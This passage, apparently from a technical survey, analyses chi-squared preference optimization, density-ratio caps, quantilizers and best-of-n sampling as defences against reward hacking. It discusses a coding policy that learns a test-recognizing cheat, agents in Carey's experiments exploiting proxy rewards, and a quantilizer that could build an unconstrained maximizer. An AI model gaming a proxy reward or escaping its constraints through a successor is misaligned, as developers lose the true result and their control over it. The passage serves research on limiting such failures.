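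The theorem describes how the loss scales, but its bound is far too loose to certify a particular model. With the constants from the paper's appendix, the tuned bound is 68 V e^(2R_max) √(C(π_c) L/n). If R_max = 1, V = 2, C(π_c) = 2, and the policy class is small, with L = 10, the bound falls below 1, the whole range of the reward, only after about 20 million comparisons. Raising R_max to 3, and V in proportion, multiplies that number by about 27,000.

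The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and also appears in earlier analyses. When one output is much better than another, people nearly always choose the better one. Under the model, they do so 99.3% of the time for a reward difference of 5 and 99.8% for a difference of 6, so telling these differences apart takes many comparisons.

The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the true reward with the combined penalty. Nobody can check this for a neural network when the true reward is unknown.

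### How the penalty cancels the reward error

The proof treats the implicit reward r̂ = β(ŵ + log ŵ) as an ordinary reward model. Here ŵ is the density ratio of the learned policy to the reference policy. Maximum likelihood makes r̂ accurate on the difference in reward between two outputs from the reference policy. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on these differences. If one of the two outputs comes from a policy π instead, the mean error is at most ε√C(π), by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument from the previous section.

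π̂ is the best policy for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty. For each output, the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to the policy's probability is r̂ − β(w + log w), which is zero when w = ŵ. Since the objective is concave, π̂ maximizes it. χPO therefore solves a chi-squared-penalized problem without computing the penalty.

Write P(π) for the combined penalty. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π_c on the penalized objective,

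J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π_c) + P(π_c) + ε√C(π̂) − P(π̂).

The dangerous term is ε√C(π̂), the error on the learned policy's own outputs, because training may have sought out exactly the outputs on which r̂ is too high. But P(π̂) is at least (β/2)(C(π̂) − 1), which grows faster than √C(π̂). Whatever the value of C(π̂),

ε√C(π̂) − (β/2)C(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β).

The learned policy's coverage has disappeared from the bound. For the comparison policy, KL is at most C(π_c) − 1, so P(π_c) is at most (3β/2)(C(π_c) − 1). Adding the terms gives

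J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π_c) + (3/2)β C(π_c) + ε²/(2β).

The second term is the cost of penalizing a good policy for leaving the reference, and the third is the cost of trusting a flawed reward. The first of these two costs rises with β and the second falls. At the best β, the total is about 2.7 ε√C(π_c). Since ε shrinks as 1/√n, this has the form of the theorem. The factor V enters because the full proof also has to account for clipping. (Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that KL is at most half of the chi-squared divergence. This fails for a policy that produces only half of the reference's outputs, with 0.69 nats against 0.5, but correcting it changes only a constant.)

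A KL penalty cannot cancel the error in this way, because a policy that occasionally produces an event that is extremely rare under the reference policy can have a very large √C but a small KL divergence.

### An example with four outputs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible outputs. The probabilities of the two rare outputs depend on the number of comparisons, here n = 10:

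| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Wrongly estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The learner chooses between the two reward functions, one of which is correct. Ten comparisons contain 20 outputs, so the chance that neither rare output appears is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If neither appears, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

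The next table gives the resulting policies. DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. χPO solves w + log w = r̂/β + constant for each output, choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| β | DPO: rare and bad output | DPO: mean true reward | χPO: rare and bad output | χPO: mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9995 | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
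| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The reference has a mean true reward of 0.30. At β = 0.1, DPO almost always produces the bad output and lowers the probability of the safe output from 0.50 to 0.06, even though the safe output appeared in the data and won its comparisons with the common bad one. χPO makes the bad output about five times as common as under the reference, but it also raises the probability of the safe output to 0.72 and so does better than the reference. The highest mean true reward at any β is about 0.34 for DPO and 0.37 for χPO.

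χPO gives up reward when the estimate happens to be right. At β = 0.1, its mean true reward is then 0.62, compared with 0.97 for DPO. If the two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, the average over both cases is 0.49 for χPO and 0.50 for DPO. The benefit of χPO in this example is protection against the worst case, and a developer who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer it.

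The single prompt also understates how well DPO can do with a larger β. At β = 1/log n, its shortfall relative to always giving the safe output shrinks roughly as 1/√n, to about 0.01 at n = 10,000. To show that no β works on both prompts, the researchers add a second prompt with the same reference probabilities. On this prompt, the reward is only log 2/(2 log n) for the safe output, which is 0.15 at n = 10, and 0 for every other output. Any β large enough for DPO to do well on the first prompt gives the safe output a probability of at most two thirds on the second. Lowering β enough to fix this makes DPO do badly on the first prompt.

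DPO's loss over both prompts is then at least of order 1/log n, whereas χPO's is at most of order 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32. As in the earlier comparison of an easy prompt and a hard one, chi-squared has the advantage because a single β is used for prompts that need different amounts of restraint.

In 2024, several groups proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. The term rewards the policy for keeping the reference's outputs likely. Their guarantees resemble the one for χPO but require a convexity property that neural networks lack. The term does not help on the two prompts above, because the policies for the correct and the wrong reward function score equally on it.

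### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues report one set of experiments, which they call preliminary. They started from Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model, after supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They then trained it on 92,900 preference pairs with either DPO or χPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts, with each pair shown in random order. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with standard errors over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the data.

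| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, χPO and DPO perform equally well within the error. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. At β = 0.005 and four epochs, DPO loses almost every comparison, while χPO still wins half. χPO also declines with longer training, and its win rate at β = 0.05 falls from 56.5% to 48.0% by the fourth epoch.

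These results show that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL. As in the Rényi experiments, some of its advantage may therefore come simply from a stronger penalty.

The trained models also did not use w + log w exactly. Large ratios made training unstable, so the researchers replaced w with w^α, limited the exponent to avoid numerical errors, and ran a small grid search over α (¼ or 1) and the weight γ of the logarithm. DPO had no corresponding parameters to tune. The appendix lists 1.25 for five of the six settings and 2.00 for the other. These numbers are apparently the order of the divergence, 1 + α, which would mean that only one setting used the chi-squared form.

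With α = ¼, the penalty is weaker than chi-squared but stronger than KL. Huang and colleagues say that their proof extends to this penalty with a slower rate. The limit on the density ratio is much looser, however. For rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.005 and γ = 0.1, the optimal policy's ratio can reach about 1.6 billion, compared with 201 for the w + log w version. If the only rewarded response were a cheat with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, the optimal policy would cheat almost every time with α = ¼ and about 0.02% of the time with w + log w. The good win rates at β = 0.005 are therefore not evidence that the density ratio was limited to about 200.

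### Outputs missing from the data

The χPO loss is computed only on outputs in the dataset, and training does not sample others from the policy. An output missing from the dataset therefore adds nothing to the loss, however large its density ratio becomes. Its probability depends on how the network generalizes.

The theorem covers such outputs by assumption. The bound V on implicit reward differences applies to every pair of outputs and every policy in the class, so by the argument used for the optimum, no policy in the class can have a ratio above 1 + V/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this does not make the problem trivial, because any class of bounded reward models produces a policy class with the required property. A KL optimum could not meet a comparable requirement, since its ratios can be exponential in R_max/β. But an ordinary neural network does not satisfy the assumption automatically,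 and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing it may be impractical because it requires checking all pairs of outputs.

Where the assumption does hold, it limits a rare event's probability to p(1 + V/β). The limit loosens as the dataset grows, because the recommended β falls as 1/√n. With a million comparisons, V = 2 and β = 1/√n = 0.001, the one-in-a-million event could reach 0.2% of outputs. (The theorem's constants would call for a larger β and so a tighter limit.)

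We also can't infer much about a particular failure from a small loss in mean reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a loss of 0.01 could come from slightly worse answers everywhere or from one disastrous answer in a hundred.

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected output during training, which is called probability displacement. The lost probability moves to other outputs, possibly ones that nobody has compared. In the four-output example, χPO avoided this for the safe output only because just two policies were available. The χPO loss itself does not prevent displacement. Ratios of 1.2 on the preferred output and 0.8 on the rejected one give the same loss as ratios of 0.01 and 0.0045, because the logarithm dominates when w is small.

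In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that f does not have to be convex for a DPO-style loss to work, and they identify a condition that f must meet to prevent displacement. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses a nonconvex f that meets this condition. They report that it performs competitively with DPO in practice and has stronger theoretical guarantees.

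Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-step method that applies the penalty directly. It fits a reward model to the comparisons, then optimizes the policy on prompts that need no human labels. Because the policy generates its own outputs, the penalty applies to outputs missing from the dataset. The method replaces w in the penalty with w/(1 + ηw), which cannot exceed 1/η, so that a few huge ratios don't dominate the estimate. The theorem requires η to be at most β/(8R_max), so the deduction for an extremely unlikely output can still reach at least 8R_max, far more than any reward. This version needs no bound V, but its guarantee assumes that optimization comes close to the best policy. Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty when sampling from the reference, without training a new policy.

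### When preferences do not follow a reward

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each output has a single reward. But people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average.

The guarantee for χPO cannot extend to this case. Huang and colleagues construct two problems whose data look the same to any learner, even though the data in each cover a best policy well, with density ratios of at most 2. For any learner, in at least one of the problems, some rival policy is preferred to the learned policy at least 53% of the time in expectation, even with unlimited data. To know that no rival beats a policy, a learner must know how that policy compares with every rival, including those that produce outputs absent from the data.

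The researchers therefore propose an iterative version of χPO, which fits a model of the preferences and repeatedly improves the policy against its own previous version. The guarantee holds if, for any policy, the data cover some other policy that does nearly as well against it as the best possible rival does. Covering one good policy is not enough, but the data need not cover every policy.

### Other uses of f-divergences

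Later theory does not clearly favour chi-squared over KL. Wu and colleagues study online learning, where the learner keeps collecting comparisons on outputs from its current policy. They prove that the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T for any f-divergence that meets the condition for the reward formula. Their bound depends on f through a constant, the largest value of 1/(w f″(w)). For reverse KL this value is always 1. For their mixture of KL and chi-squared it is 1/(1 + 2w), which approaches 1 for outputs that the policy almost never produces, so the mixture's constant is no worse than KL's but may be no better. For forward KL, the constant equals the largest density ratio. Wu and colleagues measure loss by the penalized objective, so their bounds do not show which divergence leads to the higher true reward.

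They also cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, who proved that offline learning with a KL penalty can succeed when the data cover only one good policy, with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. This is compatible with the failure of DPO in the example above, because Zhao and colleagues count the KL penalty as part of the objective, while the example considers only the true reward.

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) use an f-divergence to measure the difference between outputs with above-average rewards and outputs with below-average rewards, and train the policy to separate the two groups. They report improvements over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on mathematical reasoning. A version that also learns from preference data reduced exploitation of a learned reward model in safety training. But choosing chi-squared in this method does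 not limit how far the policy moves from the reference. They prove that, with their standard choices of f, the purely reward-based version eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs, as an unpenalized optimizer would.

Developers worried about one kind of failure can also constrain it separately. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximize one group's mean reward under a KL penalty while requiring a minimum mean reward for another group. They estimate both rewards from comparisons and extend the analysis to general f-divergences under additional conditions. In principle, the second reward could be −1 for that failure and 0 for everything else. Requiring a mean of at least −0.001 would then limit the failure to at most one output in a thousand.

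This limit would hold only on average over prompts, and Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not apply to individual prompts or outputs. Comparisons also cannot determine the zero point that an absolute threshold requires, so the developer has to supply it. The method also has to learn the second reward from data. If the reference produced the outputs for a dataset as large as the one in the summarization experiment, a one-in-a-million failure would have only about a 17% chance of appearing in it.

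## Hard caps on the density ratio: quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Chi-squared and Rényi limits average over the density ratios, so a policy can still give a rare output a very large ratio. A density-ratio cap of k, which is a max-divergence of at most log k, allows no exceptions. Adding up π(y) ≤ k π_ref(y) over the outputs in an event gives

q ≤ k p.

The bound q ≤ kp holds for every event, including failures that nobody has thought of. Conversely, a policy that keeps q ≤ kp for all events must satisfy the cap, since a single output is itself an event.

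For the yardstick event and a cap of 10, the bound is one in 100,000, and it shrinks in proportion to p. A developer can also learn more from testing the reference. If 10,000 samples from the reference include no instances of a failure, the cap keeps that failure below about 0.3% of the trained policy's outputs, compared with 5% under the chi-squared limit.

### Errors with a finite mean

The same argument works for averages. For any error X that is never negative,

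E_π[X] = E_ref[w X] ≤ k E_ref[X].

A cap therefore requires only that the error have a finite mean under the reference, while chi-squared limits require a finite variance and KL limits require a finite exponential moment. For the earlier Pareto error with shape a, the worst policy under the cap samples only from the 1/k of reference outputs with the largest errors. Its mean error is a/(a − 1) × k^(1/a).

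| Shape a | Mean error under the reference | Largest mean, cap of 10 | Largest mean, chi-squared limit of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 3 | 13.9 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11 | 89 | no limit |

The developer does not need to know a to set a hard cap, but would need to know it to set a Rényi limit of finite order. If a is 1 or less, the error has an infinite mean even under the reference, so staying close to the reference cannot help.

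### Allowing a small exception

A weaker form of the cap requires, for every event,

q ≤ k p + δ.

This also limits an f-divergence, with f(w) = max(0, w − k), to at most δ. At k = 1, the divergence is total variation. The policy can follow the cap on most of its outputs and put the remaining probability δ on any outputs. With k = 10 and δ = 0.001, the yardstick event's probability can reach 0.101%, and an event that is impossible under the reference can reach 0.1%. For events with p below δ/k, here one in 10,000, δ matters more than k. Holding the yardstick event to one in 100,000 would require a δ below 0.00001.

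A limit on an average always implies some version of this weaker cap, but k may be enormous. If δ is 0.01, k is the largest ratio that a policy could have on 1% of its outputs. At the yardstick budgets, this is about 46 for order-4 Rényi, 900 for chi-squared and 10^100 for reverse KL.

A KL limit gives a stronger guarantee if the log-ratio rarely strays far from its mean. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that if a policy's log-ratio stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its mean, except with probability δ, then every event satisfies the weaker cap, with log k equal to (1 + ε) times the KL divergence. A policy that behaves normally 99% of the time and extremely 1% of the time meets this condition only if δ is at least about 0.01, which is large enough to permit the extreme behaviour.

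### The best policy under a cap

Suppose training maximizes the mean proxy reward under a cap of k on the density ratio. The best policy assigns outputs k times their reference probability, in descending order of proxy reward, until the total reaches 1, with the last output getting whatever probability remains. If a policy leaves an output with higher proxy reward below its cap while producing a lower-reward one, moving probability from the second to the first raises the mean.

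The result is a quantilizer, which samples from the reference distribution restricted to its top fraction 1/k of outputs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) states the rule using a threshold, the smallest value exceeded by at most the chosen fraction of the reference distribution. Outputs above the threshold keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a coding prompt has ten possible answers, one of which is a cheat. The proxy is accurate on all of them except the cheat, which has a true reward of 0.

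| Output | Reference | Proxy reward | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-recognizing cheat | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Correct and fast | 0.019 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Correct | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct but slow | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Misses one case | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses several cases | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
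| Half finished | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong method | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean proxy reward** | 0.499 | | 0.816 | 0.891 | 0.953 |
| **Mean true reward** | 0.498 | | 0.812 | 0.881 | 0.903 |

At k = 10, the first three outputs reach their caps and together have 0.80 of the probability. The slow solution gets the remaining 0.20, a density ratio of only 1.67. A KL penalty with β at about 0.062 achieves the same mean proxy reward, but it produces the cheat 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% under the cap, and its mean true reward is 0.854.

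The true reward barely changes between k = 12.5 and k = 50, then falls steadily to zero at k = 1,000, where the policy only cheats. The proxy reward rises throughout. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, objects that adjusting a quantilizer's risk level seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

### Taylor's guarantee

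Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She proved that, for any hidden cost c(y) that is never negative, a quantilizer with top fraction 1/k has an expected cost of at most k times the reference's. For example, sampling from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

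The proof applies the inequality for errors with c in place of X. In the ten-output example, let the cost be 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise. The reference's expected cost is then 0.001, and the quantilizer's at k = 10 is 0.01, the maximum the bound allows.

Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher mean proxy reward. Suppose a policy gives some output y* a ratio above k. Let the cost be 1/π_ref(y*) on y* and zero on everything else. The reference then has an expected cost of 1, and the policy's expected cost equals its ratio on y*, which is more than k. So only policies that obey the cap have the guarantee for every possible cost, and the quantilizer has the highest mean proxy reward among them.

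The guarantee holds without anyone approving individual outputs. *Embedded Agency* compares the reference to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random choice is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

Now let the cost be the amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward, or zero where it does not. If its mean under the reference is at most h, then

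E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[proxy reward] − k h.

This helps a developer choose k. Suppose the developer knows only that h is at most 0.01 in the ten-output example. The guaranteed true reward is 0.776 at k = 4, 0.795 at k = 5, 0.791 at k = 10 and 0.453 at k = 50, so the best choice is 5. If a larger k would raise the proxy reward too slowly to offset the extra kh, the best choice is to copy the reference. Estimating h is the difficult part. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents whose observed rewards may be wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

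### When the proxy can also underestimate

The bound above counts only overestimates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if a developer knows only the net error. His reference is a distribution over human demonstrations, in which the average hidden loss, minus any hidden gains, is at most h. If the proxy never underestimates an action by more than c, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

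E_π[proxy reward] − k h − (k − 1) c.

Even a modest c makes the guarantee very weak. At k = 10, c = 0.1 subtracts 0.9, nearly the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. The demonstrations may contain large hidden losses offset by hidden gains, and the quantilizer may keep the losses but drop the gains.

Carey proves that a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when hidden gains are limited but hidden losses are not. When losses are limited and gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying the demonstrations. When neither is limited, only copying has any guarantee. In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey judges that an agent acting autonomously on general tasks is probably in this last situation, because its actions could have far-reaching good or bad effects.

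Both works also criticize methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. Such methods tend to settle on a single action, where the density ratio is infinite if actions are continuous. This criticism does not apply to a KL penalty with a bounded reward, because the KL optimum stays spread out and its density ratio is at most exp(R_max/β). This bound is itself a cap, although often a very loose one.

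### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In Mountain Car, the car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right, and an agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell. In Video Pinball, the true reward is the game's score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The proxy is the score without the penalty, and the agent trapped the ball.

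To build each quantilizer, he ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared the results with imitation of all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy, using five random seeds for the quantilizers.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the proxy optimizers on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation, but those trained on larger fractions did not improve on it substantially. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the proxy optimizers but not, in general, for imitation.

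Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward could never be positive. But the guarantee applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, which Carey's networks only approximated. A small fraction also leaves little training data. Video Pinball had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about four. The experiments are therefore better evidence about imitation from small datasets than about the cap.

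### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method uses the reference model directly. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return an output from a given event only if at least one of the n draws falls in that event, so

q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n p.

The density ratio is therefore at most n. The same bound holds for any rule that returns one of n reference samples, however flawed or manipulated the proxy is.

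If no two outputs have the same proxy reward and each output is individually improbable, best-of-n gives an output that beats a fraction u of the reference a ratio of n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under the best-of-n policy gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With ties, the formula is an upper bound. For n = 10, it gives a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 4.26. These are well below the yardstick budgets of 2.303 and 9, respectively, because only outputs ranked near the top have a density ratio close to 10.

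Under the same cap, a quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy reward than best-of-n sampling. With k = 10, its output ranks above 95% of the reference distribution on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10. A quantilizer needs a cap of only 5.5 to reach 91%. On the ten-output prompt, both methods produce the cheat just under 1% of the time, but the mean proxy reward is 0.891 for the quantilizer and 0.854 for best-of-10.

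Sampling can also approximate a quantilizer when its threshold is unknown. One method draws 100 outputs from the reference, ranks them by proxy reward, and returns one of the top ten at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the density ratio never exceeds 100/10 = 10. On average, the returned output beats 94.6% of reference outputs. This method takes ten times as many samples as best-of-10, which has the same cap.

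### Exact caps and trained caps

These caps hold exactly, but only if the method samples from the reference for every request. Training a network to imitate the sampler avoids this repeated sampling but loses the guarantee. The sampler produces the yardstick event with probability at most one in 100,000, but an imitator within 0.01 nats of it in reverse KL could produce the event 0.23% of the time. Testing the trained model cannot confirm a cap either, because the output with the largest ratio may never appear in the tests.

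A developer who can compute the probability of a complete output under both models can restore a cap after training. The developer draws an output from the trained policy and accepts it with probability min(1, m/w), where w is the output's density ratio and m is a chosen maximum, drawing again after each rejection. The accepted outputs have a ratio of at most m/A, where A is the acceptance rate. With m = 10 and 5% of outputs rejected, the cap is about 10.5. If the trained policy has moved far from the reference, the acceptance rate falls, which makes sampling slower and the cap looser. Clipping token ratios during training, as described earlier, does not guarantee a cap on the ratio for complete outputs.

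### Chi-squared rejection sampling

Best-of-n has only one setting, which controls both how widely it searches and how far it can move from the reference. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the resulting loss. Let s be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference, and let C be the coverage coefficient of a good policy used for comparison. Up to constant factors, best-of-n's shortfall in true reward is at most

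R_max C log(R_max/s)/n + s√n.

Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because a good output is more likely to be among them. It also increases the second term, because the samples include outputs from further into the tail, where the proxy may be wrong. With the best n, the shortfall is of order (R_max C s² log(R_max/s))^(1/3).

No method can guarantee a shortfall below √C · s/4 for every problem. With R_max = 1, C = 16 and s = 0.001, this limit is 0.001, while the best-of-n formula gives about 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot avoid the slower s^(2/3) rate, because for every n there is a problem on which its shortfall is that large.

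Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared optimum derived earlier, for the objective E_π[r] − (β/2)χ². The method has three steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference and use their proxy rewards to estimate the multiplier λ, so that the density ratios of the chi-squared optimum average 1.
2. Draw more outputs and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the largest ratio that the optimum could need.
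3. Return the first accepted output, or one further reference sample if none of the N is accepted.

M is of order R_max/β, so the method needs roughly R_max/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL optimum in this way can take about exp(R_max/β) samples.

With the right β, the shortfall is of order √C s, which is the best possible rate. Once N is large enough, drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee, because β alone controls how far the policy moves. Choosing β well still requires some knowledge of C and s.

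Best-of-n achieves nearly the same rate if the comparison policy satisfies a modest density-ratio cap. This covers pass-or-fail tasks, where the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

The experiments fit that analysis. Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using four reward models and questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. On GSM8K, with the smallest reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the reference, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, about its margin of error. For Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison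 also used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but a fixed n for best-of-n. The results show that the method protects against drawing too many samples, but they are only weak evidence that it outperforms best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Copyright and near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak apply a density-ratio cap to copyright. The rare event is an output substantially similar to a protected work, and the reference is a "safe" model trained without access to that work. A generative model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its max-divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k. They measure this divergence in bits, so k caps the density ratio at 2^k. If a safe model would reproduce a long passage with probability 10^−30, a model with k = 20 would do so with probability at most about 10^−24.

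One construction splits the training data into two parts, so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and trains a model on each part. For every output, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, they sum to one minus the total variation distance between the models, so the final probability of any output is at most 1/(1 − total variation) times its probability under either model. If the total variation distance is 0.9, the cap is 10. A passage that only one model has memorized stays improbable because the other model almost never produces it.

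The guarantee is relative to the safe model. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition permits the copying. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the definition does not prevent copying in less obvious cases. The cap applies to one prompt at a time, and a user can send a fixed series of prompts and recover a few bits of the training data with each one. At one bit per prompt, 100 prompts allow a combined ratio of 2^100, about 10^30. He also shows that for some training algorithms, a prompt containing only a work's unprotected ideas can make the protected model reproduce that work verbatim.

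Cohen recounts other criticisms. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the definition gets the law wrong, because a copier has no defence in showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. Several groups doubt that developers can remove duplicates thoroughly enough to keep each work in only one part of the data. Cohen still says that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings.

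His own proposal compares a user's results with those in a hypothetical "clean room", where the model has never seen the work or anything derived from it. If the user's probability of copying the work in the clean room is at most β, then it must be at most κ with the real model. This covers everything the user does with the model, including choosing prompts based on earlier outputs. He proves that differentially private training provides this protection if the data meet a strict condition on duplicates.

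### What a cap costs

If the proxy reward is normally distributed, capping the density ratio gives up only a modest amount of it. A cap of k = 10 allows sampling from the top tenth of the distribution, which averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, while a KL limit of 2.303 nats allows an average of 2.15. Raising k to 100 increases the capped average to 2.67 but also allows ten times the hidden harm.

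A hard cap severely limits performance when the reference policy rarely succeeds. If an event has probability p under the reference, a policy can produce it with probability q only if the cap k is at least q/p. If the reference gives a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, a cap of 10 limits the success rate to 0.1%. A success rate of 90% requires k = 9,000, which would also allow the one-in-a-million failure to occur up to 0.9% of the time. A cap loose enough to make a particular rare output reliable therefore removes most of the protection against others of similar rarity.

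A better reference can make the cap less restrictive. Fine-tuning on good examples might raise the probability of the correct answer from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and a cap of 10 would then allow the model to give that answer every time. The cap does not apply to the fine-tuning, however, so the fine-tuning must be trustworthy. The base models in *The Invisible Leash* could solve nearly everything that their trained versions solved, but they often had thousands of attempts. Matching the trained models' reliability could therefore still require a cap in the thousands.

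A second objection is that k times an unacceptable risk is also unacceptable. If the reference causes a disaster once in a thousand outputs, a cap of 10 allows one in a hundred. Even a one-in-a-million failure rate may be too high for a widely used system. At ten million outputs a day, the reference would fail about ten times a day, and a system under the cap could fail about 100 times. To show by testing alone that the capped system's failure rate is below one in a million at k = 10, a developer would need about 30 million reference samples with no failures. The cap makes such a calculation possible but does not make the reference safe. Where a single failure would be an irreversible disaster, developers would need other safeguards as well.

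Harm can also come from common outputs, which the cap barely restricts. If the reference omits an important safety warning half the time, a cap of 2 or more allows the policy to omit it every time. Developers can at least find and correct common faults by reading ordinary outputs.

This reply is weaker when the effects of ordinary actions are hard to see. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, which cancel on average. If the proxy slightly prefers the harmful half, a quantilizer with k = 2 takes only harmful actions. *When to use quantilization* suggests looking for tasks where slightly better-than-human performance is enough, where the proxy and the demonstrations together reflect everything important, and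 where the agent would not make large unseen benefits rarer. The post leaves open whether important real tasks meet these conditions.

An agent that only has to reach a satisfactory score could do so by building a maximizer to do the task. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its reference distribution. If the reference distribution builds a maximizer with probability p, a quantilizer with density-ratio cap k does so with probability at most kp. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, and the cap on its own choices does not bind an agent that it builds.

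## From single tokens to long outputs and visited states

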